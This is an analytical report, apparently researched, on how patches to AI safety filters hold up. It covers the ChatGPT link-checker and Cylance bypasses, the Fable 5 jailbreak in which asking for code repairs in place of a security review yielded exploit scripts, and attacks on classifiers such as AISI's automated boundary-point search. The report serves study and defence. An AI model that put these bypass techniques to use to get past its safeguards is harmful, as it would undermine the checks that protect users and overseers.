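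ChatGPT had an exemption like this in its link checker, which decides whether links and images are safe to load. *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025), an advisory from the security company Tenable, reports that the checker always approved links on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Some Bing links forward visitors to other websites, so a link could pass the check and still lead to a malicious page. Tenable told OpenAI in December 2024 and was still asking for an update in March 2025. OpenAI had not fixed the problem when Tenable published the advisory. OpenAI later cited forwarding as one reason a list of trusted sites doesn't provide enough protection.

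The antivirus product from Cylance, a company then owned by BlackBerry, used a neural network to score programs from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most harmless). Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how security researchers took the product apart and found a second mechanism that could override the score. It compared each program with a few dozen stored profiles, one of which was named after a popular online game.

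The researchers guessed that the neural network had once wrongly flagged the game, and that Cylance had added the profile as a quick fix and later retrained the network to recognise the game as safe. If so, the retraining might have made the network give too much weight to text from the game's program file as a sign of safety. When they added some of this text to a known hacking tool, the tool's score rose from −852 to 999. The same method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384.

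The evidence that an exemption opened the hole in Cylance's product is weaker than the evidence for the hole itself, though researchers often cite the case that way. The attackers never used the exemption. They considered disguising malware as an exempt program but decided it was too hard, because the comparison used thousands of features. They used the profile mainly as a clue to what the network might trust. Text from other games worked just as well, so the network may have learned that games are usually harmless, whether or not Cylance had given any of them special treatment. Skylight Cyber described its account of Cylance's motives as speculation.

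A fix may leave or create another target if a stranger can influence what reaches a component that can overrule the rest of the filter, or what falls into a category of input that gets special treatment. Anthropic's test string had this fault.

### Exchanging one error for the other

A developer can also respond to a missed attack by making the filter stricter, but this produces more false positives. They are especially hard to avoid in cybersecurity. In the spring of 2026 the security company LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be testing its defences. LayerX reported this to Anthropic, but the loophole was still open weeks later, according to The Indian Express. Closing it might have stopped some criminals, but also companies trying to test their own networks. LayerX's chief executive, Or Eshed, thinks leaving the loophole open will lead to so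 many attacks that AI companies will have to change their approach.

Extra false positives can also weaken protection against the attacks the patch is meant to stop. OpenAI points out that frequent warnings about harmless links can train people to click through without thinking. Suppose a filter flags 90 of every 100 dangerous links, and users heed 95% of its warnings because they rarely see one. The filter protects them from about 86 dangerous links. A stricter version flags 99, but it interrupts users so often that they heed only half of its warnings, so it protects them from about 50.

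A developer who announces that a new version misses fewer attacks, without giving the rate of wrongful blocks, may only have lowered the threshold for blocking. Testers can check this by setting the old and new versions to block the same share of harmless requests, then comparing how many harmful ones each catches. If the numbers are the same, the patch reduced missed attacks only by blocking more harmless requests.

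### Telling attackers what was wrong

A patch can help an attacker find the flaw it repairs. Suppose an update makes a program reject names longer than 100 characters. Anyone who compares the two versions will see the new rule and suspect that long names cause trouble in the old one. The attacker can then look for people who haven't installed the update.

*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that takes a program and its patched version and automatically tries to produce an input that exploits the flaw in the old version. It succeeded for five Microsoft programs, using patches that Microsoft had distributed through Windows Update. The paper's abstract reports that this often took minutes or less. Windows Update delivered patches to different users over a long period, so an attacker who got one early could have targeted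 people still waiting for it.

Errata Security called the paper overstated in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008). Turning a patch into a working attack takes many steps, and the system automated only one of them, in certain cases. Hackers had also been studying patches by hand for years. The criticism weakens the claim about automation but supports the broader point that patches reveal information, since hackers would hardly have kept studying them otherwise.

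This risk is smaller for a filter that runs only on a company's servers, because the company can replace it for everyone at once and outsiders can't directly compare the two versions. An outsider can still send the same borderline requests before and after an update. If the new version refuses a dozen requests on one subject that the old version answered, the outsider learns what worried the developer. That may suggest an attack on another company's filter, though it doesn't provide a way past the new version.

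Published guard models are more like the Microsoft programs, because anyone can keep the old version and compare it with the new one. The weights are much harder to interpret than a few lines of new code, but an attacker can run both versions on thousands of texts and find those that only the new one catches. Those texts will still get past the old version, which some applications will go on using for months.

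A fix can endanger people who still depend on the old version, because outsiders can examine the new version or read about the flaw. This happened in September 2019, when Skylight Cyber released the text that fooled Cylance's product. Cylance had told Skylight that the business edition was safe, but the home edition was still vulnerable.

### Sending attackers to another route

A patch can also protect one product and leave a similar one exposed, as happened with the Cylance home edition and ChatGPT's link checker. OpenAI introduced the link checker in December 2023, but the blog Embrace The Red reported that it was missing from some places, including the Mac and iPhone apps. An attacker who failed against the website could try someone who used an app. The blog's author, who has seen this problem in his own security work, expects it to recur because some developers in a large company won't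 know that the protection exists.

Attackers can also target a different company. Willison had admired how Anthropic designed Claude's web-fetching tool to prevent data theft, but in 2026 Ayush Paul found a hole in that too. A person who wants forbidden help, rather than someone else's data, can avoid the large companies by using a model that anyone may download and modify. The Indian Express describes a method called Heretic for removing such a model's safety training. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said this had been very complicated a year earlier but people could now do it from a phone.

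None of these sources measures how many blocked attackers go elsewhere. Some presumably give up, and others have to accept a less capable model, so a patch can reduce harm even if most blocked attackers keep trying. But a developer who counts attacks only on the patched route will overestimate the benefit. If 100 people stop attacking a website and 60 of them start attacking the app, a developer who checks only the website will count 100 fewer attackers when there are really 40 fewer.

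A developer can look for this problem before an attack by listing every product and connection that reaches the same data or ability and checking which ones have the new protection. If attacks on the patched route fall but reports of harm stay level, attackers have probably found a route that is not on the list.

### Does total vulnerability fall over time?

*JailMeter* (2026) provides some evidence that at least some patches do more than move the weakness. It tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families and found that success generally fell with newer models, most clearly within a family. But developers could have trained the newer models on already published methods. The result shows progress against known attacks, which is valuable because many attackers copy what they find online, but it is weaker evidence of progress against attacks designed for a new model.

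*PandaGuard* (2025) found no such steady improvement. In its tests, safety varied more among newer models, and some did worse than their predecessors. Alibaba's Qwen3, for instance, could be less safe than Qwen2.5. Progress therefore seems to depend on how much effort a developer puts into safety with each release.

Robustness can also improve and then decline within one company's models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used matched attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1. Fable 5 resisted them much better than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 lost most of the gain. Opus 4.8 was weakest on operational and technical requests, Fable 5 on requests for information, and Fable 5.1 on requests where persuasion could change its answer. A customer who tested Fable 5 and then upgraded to Fable 5.1 without testing again could have ended up with a less robust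 model that had a different weak point.

Some old weaknesses do disappear. Earlier researchers reported that attacks in languages with little training data succeeded 79% of the time against GPT-4. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) tested newer models for the same weakness in Hausa, a West African language. GPT-5.1 was still less safe in Hausa than in English, by 14.6 percentage points, but Claude 4.5 Opus was safer in Hausa, scoring 44.6% against 37.1% in English. The paper suggests that developers used the earlier research to train their models. If so, publishing the weakness led to its repair, but this is only a hypothesis. Claude's low score in English also shows that closing the gap between languages did not make the model safe.

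Gemini 3 Pro had no gap either, but only because it did badly in every language. A small gap is similarly hard to interpret in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which measures how much more often models give unsafe answers under attack than without one. The average difference was 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8% in the previous edition. According to the benchmark's discussion, this drop should not be read as progress, because the models, prompts, attacks and evaluators had all changed. The difference can also shrink because a model gives more unsafe answers when it is not under attack.

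Changing a model's safety training may move its weaknesses as well as reduce them. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared which prompts succeeded against different versions of a model. The correlation was 0.256 lower between two versions that shared a training run but had different safety data than between two runs with the same data. Nearly all of the difference came from one prompt collection, WildJailbreak, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. The result is still a good reason to repeat old tests after changing the data, even if the change fixed the reported problem.

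These studies compare whole models, which differ in many ways besides their patches. Apollo's test of Anthropic's coding agent came closer to measuring the effect of one change, and there the new judge gained more than it lost. Embrace The Red follows a single filter for longer, from the first link checker in 2023 to the version OpenAI described in 2026, and concludes that attacks have become more complicated but OpenAI has not solved the problem. This is one expert's judgement, without a success rate for each version, but it agrees with the better results above. Patches can make a filter harder to beat without removing all its weaknesses.

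### How many fixes hold?

We can't infer how often patches fail from the failures described so far. Radware published an account of ZombieAgent because the attack worked. If its researchers had found no way around OpenAI's patch, they would probably have had nothing to publish.

Selective reporting can greatly distort the record. Suppose developers release 1,000 patches and 50 of them fail. Researchers write up 40 of the failures but only five of the 950 patches that hold. Someone who reads all 45 accounts will see an 89% failure rate, although the real rate is 5%.

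Other failures are never published, which biases the record in the opposite direction. According to The Indian Express, people who discover jailbreaks sometimes keep them private so that AI companies won't fix them. A patch may therefore appear to work because the people who can beat it keep quiet. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the published cases give neither a minimum nor a maximum for the failure rate.

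Cylance's repair is a useful counterexample because someone tested it and reported success. BlackBerry (2019) said it had added protection against tampering, made the network less likely to give certain features too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. These changes went further than blocking text from one game. The CERT Coordination Center, an American centre that handles reports of software flaws, nevertheless expected the remaining features to leave attackers enough room for similar tricks, according to its notice *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019).

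SE Labs, an independent testing company, then tried the original technique and some others on the updated product. BlackBerry reported in September 2019 that the product's machine learning had caught every altered file. The result counts against the notice's prediction, though not decisively, since a fixed set of tests can't rule out an attack that someone might find with more time. BlackBerry had also commissioned the test, and companies are more likely to publicise tests they pass.

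Reports of successful patches can also mislead when they cover only attacks older than the patch. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a small add-on that reduced the success of three known kinds of jailbreak from 100% to 0%. The researchers had trained it on harmful requests in general, so it did more than memorise those jailbreaks. But they compared it with a model that had not yet had safety training, which was easy to improve on. All three attacks also predated the add-on, so the figures don't measure how it would fare against an attack designed to defeat it by someone who knew about it.

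To estimate how often fixes fail, researchers would have to choose a group of patches before knowing how they turned out, attack each with similar effort, and publish every result. The studies of successive models come closest to this, and their results are mixed. They support the claim that a patch can leave or create a target, and the individual cases show how this happens, but they don't establish that most patches do.

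## What happened when a bypass took Claude Fable 5 offline?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, the request went to a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8.

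According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards kept the public from using that ability through Fable 5, so bypassing them could be far more useful to an attacker than bypassing a weaker model's filter.

### Two claims of a jailbreak

Within days, two unconnected claims of a jailbreak appeared. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator made the first on X. According to SecurityWeek, the hacker posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and other sensitive subjects, along with what was allegedly Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Anthropic replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. The system prompt proves little either way, because Anthropic publishes such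 prompts itself. The filter permits general information on many sensitive subjects, so the screenshots are also weak evidence unless they show answers the filter should have blocked.

Researchers at Amazon made the other claim in a report that Anthropic showed privately to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She describes the report in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos 5 and an Opus model open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to repair the code. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps.

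Anthropic's account sounds more serious. Anthropic says the method got Fable 5 to identify a number of flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The two accounts may well describe the same output, because a script that tests a repair often has to attempt the attack that the repair should stop. Running the same script on an unrepaired copy of the program would demonstrate the attack.

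CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that both claims alarmed the US government. Anthropic names only Amazon's report as the reason for what followed.

### Why everyone lost access

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass, according to a WIRED report, *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026). White House officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review it, and the agency said it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails.

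On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, placing both models under export controls. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that the controls covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. Foreign people inside the country were included because US rules treat giving controlled technology to a noncitizen as an export, wherever that person is (Fortune, 2026). The order therefore applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

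The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5, which had been available for only three days before the suspension, returned worldwide on 1 July after 19 days offline.

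The bypass may not have been the only reason for the controls. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. If so, no change to Fable 5's filter could have fully met the government's concern.

### How serious was the bypass?

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to a later reconstruction by Fortune (2026). They also objected to Anthropic's response. David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks also said that the government acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, Tom's Hardware reports. A senior official told Politico,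 as quoted by IAPP, that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor flaws that were already known. It said other public models could find them without any bypass.

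Anthropic later backed this up with tests. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5, though Anthropic describes all three as less capable. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit.

These tests are good evidence that Fable 5 did nothing special in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have achieved on harder code. Researchers can check a model's answers when the flaws are known or planted, but many models can find such flaws. To learn whether the bypass gave access to Mythos 5's unusual abilities, someone would have to try it on flaws that other models miss, and neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes such a test. Officials could reasonably worry that it did give access to those abilities, but the government has published no evidence of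 this.

Anthropic also warned that new releases would essentially stop if every developer had to withdraw a model over a narrow jailbreak. That would follow if any bypass were enough to force a withdrawal, but according to Sacks, the government acted because Anthropic would not fix this one. A company can meet a requirement to fix a bypass as long as a fix is possible.

Moussouris argued that the researchers had not bypassed anything, because Fable 5 had done defensive work. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, so any attempt to remove the behaviour would make the model worse at defence. Anthropic had asked for her opinion, but she said it was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls.

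Dozens of security experts signed an open letter supporting Moussouris's position. CyberScoop reports that they called Mythos-class models good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The letter is useful evidence of what other models can do, but weaker evidence about the bypass, because Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report.

In early July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block. Much of the list concerns dual-use work, which can help both attackers and defenders.

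| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, repairing simple or known flaws | Allow |

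Most of what Moussouris describes belongs in the last two rows. The exploit appears to belong in the second row, because Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The filter therefore probably did fail once by Anthropic's own rules, and "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is too generous a description of the whole report. But the failure was minor, because Haiku 4.5 could also provide an attacker with the same thing.

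### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has started drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale uses four dimensions to rate a bypass from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

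| Dimension | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth of the gain | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
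| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

The first two dimensions concern what an attacker gains, and the other two concern how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

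Capability gain counts more than the other dimensions because a score of zero on it ends the assessment at CJS-0. Based on Anthropic's tests, the Amazon bypass would presumably be rated CJS-0, even though newspapers had described the technique. An official who believed the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities would give it a higher score. The scale would not have settled the dispute in June, but it would have focused both sides on a testable question, whether other models could do the same work.

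Anthropic illustrates the idea with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw then, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been severe. A jailbreak that does the same today scores zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

This is a sensible way to measure how much danger one jailbreak adds, but it is less reassuring as a guide to the overall danger. Suppose five companies sell models that will all perform the same harmful task. A bypass that unlocks the task in a sixth company's model adds little, so it gets a low rating. Any of the other five could likewise argue that fixing its own model would make little difference. The task would remain available from all six companies, even though none of them had a jailbreak rated as serious.

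While Fable 5 was still offline, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a different set of four dimensions in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). Three roughly match Anthropic's: how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the material it unlocks is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The fourth is depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation or an agent's extended task. Depth is a useful addition because a bypass that yields a single answer helps much less with a cyberattack than one that keeps working while an agent carries out many steps.

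CNAS also wants government bodies to do the rating. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models across the industry and match their response to the result. An outside assessor would be particularly valuable for rating capability gain, since a developer that wants to keep its model on sale has an interest in finding that other models can do the same.

### The new classifier

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may provide some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

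Anthropic gives no such rate for reworded versions of the technique or for other ways of reaching the same behaviour. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that the center's researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* attributes the same verdict to Anthropic, so it is not a second confirmation. Still, a test by the department that had imposed the controls is stronger evidence than a company's test of its own patch.

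It is less clear what the new classifier prevents. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 4.8 was among the models that found the same flaws and reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests. Someone who repeats Amazon's experiment may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards intervene. The classifier's value depends on whether the technique can be used to find flaws that only Fable 5 can find, a possibility that worried the government and that the published tests don't rule out.

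Fable 5 already had another protection against bypasses like this one. Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and real harm begins at 80. If the classifier blocks everything above 70, a jailbreak that lowers a request's score by 20 points will let through requests that should score as high as 90. If it blocks everything above 50, the same jailbreak will only let through requests that should score 70 or less, which are harmless. However, the lower threshold also blocks users' harmless requests between 50 and 70.

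Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It argues that the jailbreaks reported by the end of June had reached only the margin, not the dangerous requests beyond it. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### Which costs came from the patch?

The wide margin is an ordinary trade-off between false positives and false negatives. Anthropic chose it before the release and expected it to frustrate users. CyberScoop reports that security workers were already joking on launch day about the basic defensive tasks they couldn't get Fable 5 to perform. Anthropic had also begun keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which it says was unpopular with customers. Both measures were affecting customers before the government had heard of Amazon's report.

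The patch caused the additional flags on coding and debugging, so it exchanged one kind of error for another, as described in the previous section. Anthropic published how often the patch stops the reported technique but not how many more harmless requests it flags, which means nobody outside the company can work out whether the exchange was worthwhile. If programmers sent ten million harmless requests a day and the patch flagged an extra one in a thousand, 10,000 more requests would go to a weaker model every day, perhaps to stop a handful of people from repeating Amazon's method.

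Moussouris had warned of this drawback before the patch existed. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she writes that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. Anthropic's admission supports her warning. She was less accurate in saying that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed", at least if blocking the reported technique counts as a fix.

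One of her examples is a question about flatulence in bees that had apparently set off Fable 5's filter for biological weapons, and she asks what the filter might do to cybersecurity work. But the patch targeted cybersecurity requests, so the example shows how strict a separate filter was. She also suspects that such a refusal leaks information.

The government's order, not the patch, caused by far the largest disruption, the loss of both models for everyone. No published account describes the patch creating a new way to get harmful help. A filter that reacts to ordinary code more often might be easier to trigger on purpose, but this is a guess.

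Other claims of jailbreaks followed. 0DIN, which runs a bug-bounty programme, said eleven techniques already in its catalogue had worked on Fable 5 within hours of the launch, though nobody has independently confirmed this. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws, to collect jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. In September it said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5, Opus 5 or the new Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest level on Anthropic's draft severity scale, so the statement doesn't rule out less serious jailbreaks.

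Anthropic also began to relax its filters. In August, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a new version had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The change mostly helps people with everyday health and educational questions, and it corrects the caution of the original release rather than a side effect of the June patch.

The change for programmers came on 1 September with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of its coding tool, Claude Code, will see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the reduction comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software flaws, which Fable 5 refused to do when Amazon's researchers first asked. Fable 5.1 still hands some tasks to an Opus model, including writing exploits and testing a network by breaking into it.

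Anthropic measured the 60% against Fable 5's previous safeguards, not the ones it launched with, so the figure can't show whether programmers now face fewer interruptions than before the patch.

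## How well do the strongest filters hold up, and can any filter be complete?

Anthropic's 99% figure for the Fable 5 patch covers one reported technique. A better test would try many techniques against the filter and the model it guards together, but most jailbreak papers attack a model on its own. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) included filters in their tests for *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* and found that at least one filter could detect nearly every jailbreak they tried.

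### Ten published jailbreaks against six filters

The team, led from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, collected 417 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. They attacked seven models by applying ten published jailbreak methods to the harmful requests, then ran six filters on the results.

Some well-known attacks did much worse when a filter was added. One method got harmful answers from a small Mistral model 99% of the time, but OpenAI's moderation filter and Llama Guard each caught nearly all of its prompts. The most effective usable filter was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model used as a judge. With GPT-4o as the target, no method got more than 4% of its attempts past o3. Llama Guard missed between 3% and 48%, depending on the method.

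The researchers also ran the filters on the original requests, without any jailbreak.

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |

Prompt Guard flagged everything, so any group of filters that includes it will detect nearly every jailbreak. This makes the main finding weaker than it sounds. The results for o3 are better evidence, but o3 wrongly flagged one harmless request in seven. It also took about seven seconds per conversation, compared with about 0.03 seconds for Llama Guard, and would cost $9,600 for a million conversations.

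These error rates are higher than a service would see on ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests were deliberately similar to the harmful ones. One asked for a history of bomb technology. A few of the "harmless" labels are also debatable. The researchers count a request for instructions on remotely accessing a cash machine as harmless, though many developers would want a filter to block it.

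Xin and colleagues make a good case that success rates measured on an unfiltered model exaggerate the danger to a filtered service. But they used the attacks as published, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them to the filters.

### A week of public attacks

Anthropic has tested its filters against people who could adapt. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company trains them from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. For example, the list allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to write many example requests and answers, and the company translates some of them and rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks. It then trains the classifiers on these examples, so when the list changes, the company can produce new training data without collecting real attacks.

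In the first test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for one jailbreak that would produce detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded, though Anthropic offered up to $15,000. However, this prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so the result is weak evidence about filters that a company could use.

Anthropic then built a version that used less computing power and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased the computing power required by 23.7%.

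In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. The participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. All 339 got past the first question, but only four got past the eighth, none of them before the sixth day. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

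The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep working on the same target. In normal use, Anthropic could have investigated people who kept triggering the classifiers, and retrained the classifiers once it knew of a weakness.

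### A cheap check before an expensive one

Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit the separation between the first version's input and output classifiers. An attacker could spread a harmful request through harmless material, or get the model to phrase its answer so that it looked harmless unless read alongside the request.

The researchers therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the request and the answer together as the model writes. Testers found fewer weaknesses in it, but it needed 50% more computing than the pair it replaced. To reduce that, the researchers added a check that runs first and needs less computing.

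In the final version, the first check is an activation probe, which adds almost no computation. It averages its scores over a stretch of text, because otherwise a single odd word could trigger it. If the average passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also checks the exchange. The system then blocks the exchange if a weighted average of the two scores (0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier) is too high.

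The probe needs a low threshold because the classifier never checks the exchanges it misses. A low threshold is workable because the probe doesn't refuse anything by itself and only passes flagged exchanges to the classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the rest needed only the probe.

The table compares the four designs the researchers tested. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

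| Design | Computing cost, compared with the first row | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new classifiers add roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

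The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the 0.38% was an increase of about 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, which would make the drop about a third. The two designs in between refused even less than the final one. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so some of the remaining refusals probably affect scientists.

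It is also hard to tell how much more robust the final version is. Testers worked on it for about 1,736 hours, made about 198,000 attempts, and found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. At the previous design's rate, they would have expected about 1.7 serious weaknesses in that many attempts, so finding one is no evidence of an improvement. At the oldest design's rate, they would have expected 3.7, but would still have found one or none by chance about one time in nine.

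Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak also depends on who does the testing. No tester in Anthropic's paid programme found one for the third design in the table. According to a footnote in the same paper, outside experts did find some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### An automated attack for $330

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2026, describes a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks using only information about whether the filter had blocked each attempt. The paper reports results for harmful biology questions that the attack had not used in its search.

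| | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Average of the best score in 50 attempts | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Number of queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost | About $330 | About $210 |

The score measures how many of the required technical details an answer contains, so 25.5% doesn't mean that a quarter of the questions got full answers. Before the attack, the average score against Anthropic's classifiers was 0%. With some additional basic prompting, it rose to 68%.

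The low price does not cover most of what the attack required. AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. AISI also needed a separate jailbreak, found by a person, to overcome the model's own refusals, though AISI says such jailbreaks are much easier to find than attacks on the classifiers.

The largest omission is that the companies had exempted AISI's accounts from bans. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the search sets off the filter relatively often, so ordinary accounts would probably have been banned long before the search finished. AISI acknowledges that Anthropic's classifiers are also meant to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets.

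AISI told both companies about the attack before publishing and withheld some details of the method. Each company developed measures against this particular attack. AISI doesn't specify which generation of Anthropic's classifiers it attacked, but it identifies the system by the 3,700 hours of public testing, which suggests the older one. The result may not carry over to the newer version, which has the probe.

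Even so, the automated attack changes how to interpret those 3,700 hours. They showed that a few hundred people would struggle to beat the filter by hand in a week, but not what a program could find with many more attempts. The attack's 660,000 queries were more than twice the number of chats in the whole public demonstration.

Anthropic had taken some reassurance from evidence that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of difficult science questions correctly in normal use, but only 32% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. If every jailbreak did this, a successful attacker would get a much less capable assistant. But the company warned in the same article that attackers could probably find jailbreaks that reduced accuracy less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since reached the conclusion in its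 title, using jailbreaks that included some from the British and American government institutes. Jerry Wei, a lead author on Anthropic's January paper, supervised the work. The Opus 4 figures are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker would get from a newer model.

### Why fixed tests make a filter look better

Developers often test a filter on a published collection of jailbreaks. This takes little work and lets them compare filters, but a high score can mean that the filter has learned those particular jailbreaks, as Young suspected of Qwen3Guard.

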